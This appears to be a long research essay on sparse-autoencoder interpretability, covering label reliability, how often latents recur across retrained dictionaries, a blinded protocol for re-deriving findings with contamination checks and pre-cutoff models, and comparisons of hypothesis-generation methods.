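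Layer 18 had five latents with coffee in their labels. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label and compared the latents' activations on all five lists. By their figures, the intended latent was the most active on only two lists, when guessing would get one right on average. The labels were therefore a poor guide to how the latents differed. Steering also had unexpected effects, as a weak push on the only tennis latent in layer 16 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer. A stronger push changed it to tennis.

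They object that papers on dictionaries show the best latents and leave the proportion of bad ones unclear. They also point out that *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which reported the Bias in Bios experiment, once claimed demonstrations on "non-cherry-picked tasks of practical value" and that a 2025 update removed the phrase.

But Ronge and colleagues selected their examples as well, and say they lacked the resources to be representative. Anyone who looks for bad labels among a million latents will find some. They counted more than 150 latents with "coffee" in the label but don't estimate what share are misleading. They argue that a few easily found failures are reason enough to worry about safety-critical uses, which seems fair. But judging how well dictionaries work for discovery requires the failure rate, which neither their failures nor Anthropic's successes provide.

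### What an unreliable latent costs

Defenders have a good reply to much of this. Peng, Movva and colleagues point out that people can test a hypothesis without the latent that suggested it. If the "coff" latent leads someone to suspect, wrongly, that headlines about coffee get more clicks, they can test the idea and drop it, so the unreliable latent wastes an afternoon but doesn't leave them with a false conclusion.

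However, searchers have limited time. A searcher who can check 20 leads will confirm ten findings if half the leads are sound, but only two if a tenth are. Unreliable latents therefore lower the raising rate even when every published result is true. Checking leads also can't recover a finding that the searcher overlooked because a latent was badly labeled.

The reply is weaker for claims about a model's mechanisms. Nobody could have corrected the list of 3,176 chat-only latents by marking texts, and Minder and colleagues had to invent a measurement to correct it. The reply also applies equally to prompts and data searches, since a false lead from a prompt wastes only time too. It is a reason not to dismiss a finding just because it began with a dubious latent, but it doesn't favour dictionaries over other sources of leads.

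### Would a second dictionary raise the same finding?

Researchers have argued much less about whether a different reader with a newly trained dictionary would reach the same finding.

Several groups have studied the part of this question that can be answered without a person interpreting the dictionaries. Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed, and different seeds can lead to different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the same activations of Pythia 160M, in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired each latent in one with a latent in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder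 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

Only 42% of the latents were shared. Across nine dictionaries trained from different seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had good labels. One, with a label score of 0.87 out of 1, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The closest latent in another dictionary responded to characters inside longer words.

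Other studies give higher and lower figures. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the models, dictionary types and matching rules differ.

| Study | Dictionaries | What differed | Latents that recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,768 latents | Seed | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 latents | Seed | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 latents | Seed | 75% on average |
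| Peng, Kleinberg and Garg | Two embedding models, about 4,000 latents | Size, up to about 131,000 latents | About 70%, in every larger dictionary |
| Peng, Kleinberg and Garg | Two embedding models | Training texts | 26–59% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 50 million training tokens instead of 500 million | 29% |

The GPT-2 study has the most detail on individual latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries that differed only in their seeds. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. With more training, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. An older type of dictionary, which penalizes total activation, had almost no unstable latents but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

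The unstable latents were active less often, and removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions. Their labels tended to describe word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while the labels of stable latents more often described phrases and broader meanings. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from their labels with 88% accuracy. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stability disappeared while label scores could stay high, so retraining revealed a problem that the label scores would have missed.

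An unstable latent may still reflect real structure in the activations. The unstable latents from different seeds covered much the same region of activation space, even though the individual latents differed. In a test with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane, dictionaries recovered the plane but usually not the individual features within it. A second dictionary may therefore contain the information behind a finding but split it into latents that get different labels.

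Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer a more optimistic account in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Peng is also the first author of the position paper in defence of dictionaries. The three prove that if a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, and certain other conditions hold, larger dictionaries recover more of those features, starting with the most common in the training data. Their tests on text embeddings broadly fit this. The directions found by principal component analysis, an older method, mostly did not overlap between different training texts, and the highest overlap was 15%.

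If common concepts enter dictionaries first, a finding about full stops or surprise is likely to recur in a second dictionary, more so than a finding about a rare concept. That would also help explain why Paulo and Belrose saw less overlap between larger dictionaries, which have room for rarer concepts. It slightly weakens the defenders' case, because rare concepts are presumably the ones a researcher without a dictionary is least likely to think of.

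These studies count how many latents recur, which may differ from how often findings recur. A finding recurs through the same latent only if a match exists, ranks highly and makes sense to the new reader. If, for illustration, the chances of these were 0.75, 0.5 and 0.6, the finding would recur this way about 22% of the time. But several latents may lead to the same finding. If any one of three latents would be enough, and each had an independent 30% chance of recurring, at least one would recur about 66% of the time. The overlap figures could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often a discovery would repeat, and none of these studies had a second person read the second dictionary.

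Retraining on a small amount of data would not settle the matter either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with references trained on 500 million. Even 5 million tokens gave reconstructions close to the reference, but for the Gemma dictionaries in the table, only 2% of latents had a strict match at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Two of the three example pairs also have the same index number in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights. With new seeds, the overlap might have been lower still. Ghosh and colleagues advise checking that a latent recurs before treating it as a scientific object. But failing to find it in a second dictionary trained on 5 million tokens would be very weak evidence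 against it, because nearly every latent fails the check at that size.

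## How can a re-derivation be blinded?

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who knew the finding or could choose which finding to publish. Measuring a raising rate requires a searcher who doesn't know the finding. Keeping the paper from that searcher is relatively easy, but whoever sets up the search makes many small decisions, and any of them can give away part of the finding.

### Where the answer leaks in

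In the dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, for example, ChatGPT's texts more often end in a full stop. The table compares what a searcher might do with and without knowing about this cue.

| Choice | Without knowing | Knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Uses whatever is at hand | Picks one that reads a full stop as a separate token |
| Dataset | Works through all 113 | Opens this one |
| Prompt | Asks how the two sets of texts differ | Asks whether they differ in formatting |
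| Layer | Uses a default, or tries several | Uses an early one, where activations depend mostly on the current token |
| Contrast pair | Compares whole texts | Compares the last few characters |
| Search terms | Tries topics and stock phrases | Tries punctuation marks |
| Stopping rule | Stops when time runs out | Stops when full stops top the ranking |
| Grading | Has to see why full stops matter | Counts "odd formatting" as a success |

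In this example, the contrast pair and the search terms reveal the most about the answer, because someone who looks only at the last few characters has almost nothing left to discover. The choice of model reveals much less.

The stopping rule is easy to overlook. Suppose a probe's ranking puts full stops at the top in 2 of a model's 20 layers. A searcher who has time to read the rankings for only three randomly chosen layers has a 28% chance of seeing at least one of those two, while a critic who keeps trying layers until full stops appear will always succeed.

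The answer can also leak in ways unrelated to the choice of method. A folder called "punctuation_test" reveals what to look for, and merely asking someone to search a dataset suggests that it contains something. The dictionary's labels can leak the answer too, because a labelling model that was exposed to the paper may label a vague latent "full stops at the end of machine-written text".

### Planting something to find

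A keeper can keep the searcher ignorant of a finding by creating it. For example, the keeper could take texts by two groups of writers, make all the texts end the same way, and then add a final full stop to 80% of one group's texts and 40% of the other's. No published paper mentions this cue, and the keeper knows the correct answer. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026), an essay on discovery in physics, proposes doing this on a larger scale by giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws.

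The weakness of planting a cue is that the keeper also decides, often without meaning to, how hard it is to find. A natural cue usually comes with others. For example, ChatGPT's texts differ from human ones in length and tone as well as in their endings. A planted cue may stand alone and so be easier to see, or it may be too faint for any method to find.

Both problems arise when researchers plant behaviours in models. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared models' replies to 1,000 everyday prompts to find differences between them. One test model had been fine-tuned to assume that its user was female, but the prompts rarely brought this out, so any method that relied on the replies would miss it. Another had learned to give risky financial advice, and its average reply had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. A searcher who notices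 this can guess that someone has tampered with the model, and will keep looking.

Planting also limits tests to behaviours that somebody thought to plant. Defenders of dictionaries care most about concepts that wouldn't occur to anyone, and a keeper can't easily plant those. A test of planted behaviours therefore probably favours prompts and probes, which work best when the concept is easy to name.

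### Withholding what people already know

The keeper can instead use concepts that people have already labeled in the data and hide the labels from the method. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, the image study described earlier, does this, and its concepts are at least natural ones.

Labels can still influence a study after a dictionary has been trained without them. The team used labelled training images to choose among its dictionaries and, in one comparison, to choose the image model's layer for each method. In a test on butterflies, a co-author with expertise in wing patterns judged whether the top-ranked latents matched traits that distinguish lookalike species. The equivalent in the punctuation example would be to train 20 dictionaries without labels, keep the one with the best latent for full stops, and have someone who knows the answer interpret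 its latents. The team reports these steps openly and presents the study as a check on the method before any real discovery. In a blinded test, researchers would have to choose the dictionary without the labels and have outsiders interpret the latents.

Known concepts are also an unrepresentative sample, because people tend to name things that are common or conspicuous. In the same study, dictionaries were worse at recovering fish body parts that took up little of the images. If undiscovered concepts are mostly rare, a test on known concepts will overstate how many undiscovered ones a dictionary would find.

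### Using a searcher who hasn't heard

The third approach uses a real finding and a searcher whose knowledge ends before the finding was published. People who haven't read the paper qualify, and the organisers can ask them afterwards whether they recognised the dataset. But such people are scarce, and each can search for a given finding only once. An AI agent can start over hundreds of times, but its training text may include the finding.

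Telling the agent to forget doesn't work well. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models 477 forecasting questions, some of which had been settled before the models' training text ended, and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. The instruction closed only 48% of the accuracy gap between questions whose answers the models could have read and questions whose answers they couldn't have. The models' written reasoning appeared to follow the instruction, with about 98% of it free of references to later facts. Models trained specifically to reason had larger gaps.

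The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. They used the Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability forecast. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text covered most or all of that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training text ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. The two models were about equally good on questions that neither could have read about.

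*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) is somewhat more encouraging. It tested whether a model playing a character would use information the character couldn't have. Eleven open-weight models did so in most replies, but most of the six proprietary models kept to what the character knew. Such a slip is visible in a conversation, but nobody can tell from reading an agent's work that it looked at punctuation a little sooner than it otherwise would have.

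Another option is to disguise the task. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) had a model with 20 billion parameters choose between rival explanations in three historical scientific disputes and two invented ones. The model was right 87% of the time when the descriptions used the real names and 48% when they used arbitrary ones, where guessing would give 50%. The paper concludes that the model seemed to be recalling answers rather than judging. But accuracy on the invented disputes also fell, from 83% to 25%. The model had no history of those to recall, so informative names must have helped in some other way. Renaming can therefore make a task harder as well as disguise it. It also doesn't always disguise the task. The model was still right every time about relativity, whose formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. Similarly, calling the two groups of texts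 A and B may not disguise them, because a model may recognise ChatGPT's style.

### Checking what a model has read

A safer choice is an ordinary model older than the finding. Developers don't always disclose when a model's training text ends, but the text can't be newer than the model. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) therefore uses public release dates as a conservative limit. By that standard, Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) and Qwen2.5 (September 2024) can't have been trained on the 2025 paper by Kantamneni and colleagues. The keeper should also look for earlier drafts, talks and forum posts, and use a fixed copy of the model with no web access.

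If the release date doesn't settle the matter, the organisers can test whether the answer was in the training text, which is called contamination. *IdeaScientist* (2026) describes a system that proposes research ideas and could retrieve only papers from before January 2026. Each of the system's five underlying models was then given the titles of ten later papers and asked what the papers contained. According to the paper, the results don't rule out that the models knew some papers. A title-only question is a sensible screen, but a model that can't describe a paper may still have picked up a hint from it.

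Guessing can also look like memory. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter had been above 2%. One model trained only on text up to 2011 still reached an AUC of 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, apparently because its answering habits happened to match good and bad periods. They therefore compare each model with models that can't have known the answers, instead of with the chance level of 0.5. Six of seven modern models scored higher than such a reference model.

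The same comparison is needed for punctuation. Suppose a new model, asked how the endings of texts by ChatGPT and by people differ, mentions full stops 65% of the time, and a model from before the paper does so 60% of the time. Only the difference of 5 percentage points could come from having read the paper, so the 65% figure alone would overstate contamination.

Other tests use a model's word-by-word predictions to judge whether it has seen a document. Arunkumar and colleagues found that the resulting scores mostly reflected the document's period and type. Counting exact passages in the training text works better when that text is searchable. For OLMo-2, an open model, such counts showed that documents from the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee stopped in November 2022, about a year before the model's official cut-off. Training data that ends early is harmless here, but data from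 after the official cut-off would spoil the re-derivation.

### Language models from the past

Some researchers now train models only on text from before a chosen date. ChronoGPT has a version for the end of each year from 1999 to 2024, with about 1.5 billion parameters. *SciTBERT* (2026) provides a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2025, trained on scientific papers and patents. The SciTBERT models fill in missing words and can't write hypotheses, but they might be useful for a date-limited data search.

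Their makers also have to be careful with later training. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), every yearly model was trained to follow instructions using text written before 1999. This kept later facts out, but according to the paper, it may also have blurred what was distinctive about each year.

Other models are trained only on much older text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, on text up to 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a model trained on Polish text from before 1918. According to the paper, the catalogue date of an old document may be wrong and has to be checked.

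Such errors do get through. An early version of talkie could list Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-parameter version contains some information about the Second World War and the United Nations. TypewriterLM contained information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both facts to journals that the catalogue had dated by the year of their first volume. Modern models can also influence a model during later training. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers, and the early version began answering in listicles as a result.

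To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked several of these models about historical events from before and after their cut-offs. In the percentages below, an answer counts as correct if it added accurate information about the event, even without the right year.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters (billions) | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 1930 | 13 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
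| TypewriterLM, larger tuning set | 1913 | 7.24 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The last column may understate leakage, because these models also fail to recall most of what they probably did read. If leaked events were as easy to recall as earlier ones, the estimated share of later events in the training text would be about 1.7% for talkie (0.9/53.3) and about 3% for TypewriterLM. The true share would be higher if leaked events appear in fewer documents, as is likely, and lower if some correct answers were lucky guesses.

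Such a model could be tested on whether it can reach a discovery made after its cut-off. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model with knowledge up to 1911 could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* mentions a recent attempt, Machina Mirabilis, but treats the question as open. Levine and colleagues suggest the helicopter, Turing's 1936 paper on computation and xerography as targets for talkie, but report no attempt at any of them.

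In a related test, researchers examined whether models that had never read about digital computers could learn to program. They showed the models a few examples in Python, then gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved far fewer problems than counterparts trained on the web, though larger ones did slightly better. Every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, a model was given a program that encodes a cipher and produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests some grasp of inverse operations, but it falls far short of invention.

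Even if a model passed Hassabis's test, the answer could have leaked through the choice of data. Somebody has to decide which pre-1911 observations to show the model, and a person who knows relativity may choose only those that point to the theory, much as BACON's programmers chose its two columns of numbers.

These models aren't yet much use as searchers for interpretability. ChronoGPT's dates are suitable, but it is very small, and even the largest model in the recent-year families that Luo and colleagues mention has only 4 billion parameters. The bigger historical models' training data contains nothing about neural networks. An ordinary model released before the finding is a better choice for now. It will be weaker than the newest agents, so its raising rates may be low for every method, but comparing methods is still fair if they all use the same agent.

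An unpublished finding avoids most of these difficulties, since even the newest model can't have read it. A laboratory that finds something with a dictionary could hold back the result for a month while others search. This would come close to what *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes as the strongest evidence, a test on an unsolved problem in which the question, the available information and the human contributions are recorded before anyone knows the result.

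### A full protocol

The protocol below combines these precautions. It needs a keeper who knows the findings, a coordinator who doesn't, and searchers and graders, who must be different people. The coordinator handles all contact with the searchers.

1. The keeper collects about a dozen findings, unpublished if possible. Some should come from dictionaries, some from cheap methods, and some from planting. A list drawn only from dictionaries would favour them.

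2. For each finding, the keeper writes an answer sheet that says what counts as a match, and seals it.

3. The keeper makes decoys. One is a copy of the ChatGPT dataset with the final punctuation and spaces removed from every text. Another is a set of human texts split at random into two groups, which has nothing to find.

4. The coordinator gives every case a neutral name and the same instruction: "List up to ten differences between set A and set B." Someone who doesn't know the findings chooses the models, layers and dictionaries, or the searchers choose them as part of the search.

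5. The coordinator screens the searchers. People say which datasets and papers they know. AI agents must predate any published finding or pass a contamination test, and so must the models that label latents or answer prompts.

6. The coordinator randomly assigns each search to the dictionary or to cheap methods, balancing the groups for experience. No searcher gets two cases with the same kind of cue, because anyone who has found one punctuation cue will look for another.

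7. Both groups get the same hours, computing budget and access to the model's outputs and activations. They stop when the budget runs out, and software records every query.

8. An editor who doesn't know the findings rewrites all the hypotheses in a common style. In the comparison by Kempf and colleagues, the dictionary method reported "pipe (\|) and hyphen (-) characters" where the prompting method reported tables, so graders could otherwise guess the source.

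9. Two graders independently compare each list with the answer sheet. They don't know which method produced the list or whether it came from the real dataset or a decoy copy. Afterwards they guess the method, and if they guess much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

10. The coordinator unseals the assignments and reports the results for every case, including those in which nobody found anything.

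The decoys show how much of the success rate comes from routine guessing. If 40% of searchers list final punctuation for the real dataset and 25% list it for the copy without the cue, the evidence in the data accounts for only about 15 points. The raising rate is still 40%, because that many searchers listed the hypothesis, but the method deserves little credit for the other 25 points.

Weak decoys prove little, and a searcher who never reports anything will pass every decoy test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* therefore recommends using several kinds of decoy, along with genuine cases to check that a method can accept something. Rejecting every decoy still doesn't establish that the remaining hypotheses are true. In the paper's test on sparse autoencoders, a screen based on how strongly latents were associated with particular tokens rejected all 16 decoys. But when the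 researchers removed the latents that passed, the effect on the model supported the proposed meaning for only 45% of them, against 0.5% of comparison latents. Graders should therefore also test the listed hypotheses on fresh texts.

Each group needs about 62 searches to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between raising rates of 30% and 10% at the usual 5% significance level. This is more feasible with AI agents than with human experts. The searches also need to cover many findings, because running one agent 62 times on one dataset only shows what happens on that dataset.

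### Who pays for the dictionary?

Setting equal budgets requires deciding whether to count the cost of training the dictionary. If training costs K, each search costs c, and m searches use the same dictionary, the cost per search is K/m + c. For example, if training cost $10,000 and each search cost $100, a single search would cost $10,100 in total, while a hundred would cost $200 each. A sceptic could spend the same $10,100 on 101 searches that cost $100 each and don't need the dictionary.

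The right figure depends on the decision. K is zero for someone studying Gemma 3, who can download dictionaries that Google DeepMind has already trained. A laboratory deciding whether to train dictionaries for a new model has to count all of K, divided by a realistic number of uses. Cheap methods also depend on things somebody else paid for, such as labelled datasets and the language models that answer the prompts, so these should be counted in the same way as the dictionaries.

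A practical solution is to run two comparison groups without dictionaries. The first gets the same search budget as the dictionary group. The second gets that budget plus extra compute for searches, equal to the dictionary group's share of the compute used in training the dictionary. If the dictionary group beats only the first, dictionaries are worth using where they already exist, but the result gives no reason to train new ones.

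### What counts as the same finding?

Searchers won't use the published wording. For the ChatGPT dataset, "machine texts more often end in a full stop" clearly matches the published finding, and so does "human texts often end in a space", which describes the same difference. "The formatting differs" is too vague. "The punctuation differs" is harder to judge because it is true and close to the answer but doesn't say that the difference is at the end of the text.

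A grader who knows the answer will be tempted to fill in what a vague hypothesis leaves out. To avoid this, the coordinator can give the hypothesis to someone who hasn't seen the finding and ask for a simple rule that sorts the texts into the two sets. If that rule works about as well as checking the final character, the hypothesis contained the finding. Someone told only that the punctuation differs might count commas throughout the texts and fail to separate the two sets.

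The answer sheet should specify in advance the required accuracy and whether a partial match earns credit. Searchers may list real differences that the keeper didn't know about, such as a phrase ChatGPT uses often. The graders should record these separately, because finding *some* flaw is easier than finding the one on the answer sheet. Lunney and Johnson made a similar point about inventions. A method that misses the full stops but finds three other flaws may still be the better tool for an auditor.

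## Which methods have raised new hypotheses in head-to-head tests?

None of the tests below meets every condition of the blinding protocol, but no method had the answer in advance. The results depend heavily on the task. Dictionaries did best at finding what predicts an outcome in a large collection of texts, and worst when AI agents used them to look for behaviours that researchers had trained into a model.

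### What predicts clicks, ratings and party

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, ran the comparison that the position paper in defence of dictionaries mainly relies on. Their method, HypotheSAEs, described earlier for headlines and clicks, uses small dictionaries of roughly a thousand latents. It selects latents that predict the outcome using the Lasso, a form of regression that sets most of its coefficients to zero. Movva and colleagues adjust the Lasso's penalty until the number of latents that remain equals the number of hypotheses they want, for instance 20. GPT-4o then suggests three labels for each latent, and the method keeps the one that best separates 100 strong examples from 100 weak ones.

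A latent might predict clicks while its label does not. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how far the two can diverge. Let Z be 1 when the latent is active on a text, Ẑ be 1 when the text contains the concept in the label, and Y be the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The separation score of the label is

S(Ẑ) = |E[Y | Ẑ = 1] − E[Y | Ẑ = 0]|

and S(Z) is the same quantity for the latent. Then

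|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(Ẑ = 0), P(Z = 0))

where precision and recall measure how well the label matches the latent. Suppose a latent separates outcomes by 0.15, precision and recall are both 95%, and latent and concept are each absent from 95% of texts. The right-hand side is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05, so the label must separate outcomes by at least 0.10 or so. If precision and recall drop to 80%, the right-hand side rises to 0.21 and the formula guarantees nothing.

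HypotheSAEs was compared with three other methods. BERTopic clusters the embeddings into topics. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and uses a language model to label the network's units. HypoGeniC prompts a language model to propose hypotheses directly from some examples and their outcomes.

The first tests had known answers. Movva and colleagues took Wikipedia articles and congressional bills that people had already sorted by topic. They gave texts in the five most common topics an outcome of 1 and all others 0, then hid the topics. A harder Wikipedia version used the 15 most common topics. They scored each method by F1, which reaches 1 only when a hypothesis marks exactly the right texts. Averaged over the three versions, the dictionary scored 0.57, BERTopic 0.51, NLParam 0.21 and HypoGeniC 0.17. The researchers asked every method for exactly as many hypotheses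 as there were hidden topics, so all of them received the same hint.

In the tests without known answers, each method proposed 20 hypotheses about which of two headlines got more clicks, 20 about Yelp restaurant ratings and 20 about the party of speakers in Congress. GPT-4o-mini then marked whether each hypothesis's concept was present in new texts. A hypothesis counted if it predicted the outcome at p < 0.0025 in a regression that included the other 19.

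| Method | Headlines | Yelp | Congress | Total of 60 | Cost for Congress | Time for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 | 18 min |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 | 905 min |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 | 3 min |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 | 575 min |

The 18 minutes include training the dictionary, so it hardly matters here who supplies the compute for that training. The two methods that rely most on language models need more compute because they have to mark every training text for every candidate concept. To keep their compute within 50 times that of HypotheSAEs, Movva and colleagues limited them to 20,000 texts, while the dictionary learned from 114,000 speeches and 200,000 reviews. This difference in data can't explain the main results, where the dictionary's lead was largest, because every method had all 8,800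 training pairs there.

BERTopic is the most informative competitor because it used the same embeddings and the same kind of selection as the dictionary, but with clusters in place of latents. It did almost as well as the dictionary on the bills, and a language model rated BERTopic's hypotheses higher when comparing their wording with the hidden topics. Its performance probably collapsed on headlines because both headlines in a pair belong to the same article, so they usually share a topic and differ in phrasing.

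The comparison with direct prompting is less convincing. Movva and colleagues ran HypoGeniC with its default settings, so GPT-4o-mini proposed its hypotheses, while the larger GPT-4o wrote the dictionary's labels. Both models are now old, and the team says prompting did badly partly because of limits on how much text a model could take in and reason about. The result is good evidence against the prompting methods of early 2025, but a current agent that can read thousands of headlines and run its own regressions would be a much stronger baseline.

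HypoGeniC did slightly better than the dictionary on one measure, the share of variation in Yelp ratings that its hypotheses explained together (0.78 against 0.76). But its best predictors included "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which is close to a definition of a bad rating, so prediction scores alone can't show whether a method has discovered something or restated the question. The dictionary's hypotheses mentioned food poisoning, rude staff and dishonest business practices.

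Movva and colleagues also checked whether their hypotheses added anything to earlier research. For Congress, they took 300 two- and three-word phrases that an earlier study had linked to one party. Counts of these phrases predicted the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant hypotheses from a longer run of 100 raised this to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 still mattered once the regression included the phrase counts. For headlines, they used five hypotheses from an earlier study that had prompted a language model, and all 15 of the dictionary's significant hypotheses added to those. The dictionary therefore produced hypotheses that earlier searches had not published. Neither check was a head-to-head test, though, because the earlier researchers had stopped looking and had not aimed for the longest possible list.

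Researchers can also build prior knowledge into the selection. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method so that the regression accounts for variables the researcher names, which should help keep familiar explanations from filling the list.

### Differences between collections, and odd pairings within them

HypotheSAEs requires an outcome to predict. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used dictionaries for the looser question of how one collection of texts differs from others. They ran each text through Llama 3.3 70B and applied a public dictionary of 65,536 latents that the company Goodfire had trained on that model. For each collection, they calculated the share of texts in which each latent was active, then selected the latents whose shares differed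 most between collections.

The first tests used film descriptions from different genres and answers in different tones, where the true difference was known. GPT-5 compared the top five latents with that difference, giving 1 for the same concept and 0.5 for a related one. The average scores were 0.75 for genre and 0.8 for tone.

They then compared replies from different language models, without anyone knowing beforehand how the models differed. Their two baselines had a language model list the differences between pairs of replies to the same prompt, then either summarise the list or cluster it. Each method offered at most ten hypotheses, and another language model checked every reply for each hypothesised property. The dictionary's hypotheses had larger gaps between models on average. One was that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than other leading models, by 20 percentage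 points.

The dictionary also used fewer tokens than the baselines. Comparing many models took 3.5 million tokens with the dictionary and 25 to 28 million with the baselines, because the dictionary processes each reply once and can reuse the result. The difference was much smaller for a comparison of only two models, at 0.7 million against 1.3 to 1.7 million. These figures exclude the training of the dictionary, which Goodfire had already done.

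A further test concerned concepts that appear together unexpectedly. Jiang and colleagues hid 10 artificial texts among 990 from the Pile. Some were in Croatian with many emojis, some explained baseball in slang, and others argued for conservative economics in an academic tone. To find such pairings, they calculated for every pair of latents

NPMI = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / −log p(i, j)

where p(i) is the share of texts with latent i, and p(i, j) the share with both. The value is 0 for unrelated latents and 1 for latents that only ever occur together. If 10 texts in 1,000 are in Croatian, 12 contain many emojis and 10 are both, the NPMI is about 0.96. They then discarded pairs whose labels had similar meanings, such as "dog" and "pet".

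The 61,521 labelled latents form about 1.9 billion pairs. A person with a probe could test only a tiny fraction of these, but this calculation covers them all, so here the dictionary makes it much easier to know what to test. The calculation recovered the planted pairings. The baseline was a language model that read all 1,000 texts and named up to ten correlations. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the texts ten times, the model found the planted pairings in some orders and missed them in others.

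The test was easier for the dictionary in one respect, because it had no ten-answer limit. Jiang and colleagues could pick out the relevant pairs among those that passed the filter because they knew what they had planted. Anyone else would have to recognise them in the list, and the team concedes that the method takes some manual work. The result shows that the right pairs were on the shortlist, but not how likely a reader would be to recognise them.

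### Two pipelines on the same replies

Jiang and colleagues ranked methods by how much more often a property appeared in one model's replies than in the other's. Kempf and colleagues, whose examples came up in connection with blinding, objected in February 2026 that this mixes two things. One is frequency, the share of reply pairs in which the property shows up at all. The other is accuracy, how often it then shows up more strongly in the model that the hypothesis names. The share of right calls minus the share of wrong ones is

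frequency × accuracy − frequency × (1 − accuracy) = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A property that appears in 10% of pairs and always points to the right model scores 0.1, the same as a property that appears in every pair and points to the right model 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

Kempf and colleagues measured the two separately and built a stronger language-model pipeline to compare with the dictionary. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between two models' replies to each of 1,000 real user prompts, and the pipeline clustered the descriptions and turned each cluster into a hypothesis. It dropped clusters in which fewer than 65% of the descriptions named the same model.

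Kempf and colleagues adapted the dictionary pipeline from Jiang and colleagues, keeping the same dictionary. They improved it by running the dictionary on the user's prompt as well as the reply, because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?" They also raised the number of hypotheses from 10 to 40. A language model judged the hypotheses from both pipelines on 500 new prompts, without being told which model each hypothesis named.

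They compared three pairs of models. One pair included the fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B with the risky financial advice, and another included the fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B with the assumption that its user is a woman. The third pair was two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with nothing planted.

| Difference | Language-model pipeline | Dictionary pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice (Qwen, planted) | Found | Found |
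| Female user (Gemma, planted) | Missed | Missed |
| Much shorter replies (Qwen) | Found | Missed |
| Shorter replies (Gemma) | Found | Found |
| More factual errors (Qwen and Gemma) | Found | Missed |
| Push for aggressive growth strategies (Qwen) | Missed | Found |
| More tables (Gemini) | Found | Found |
| More mathematical notation (Gemini) | Only indirectly | Found |

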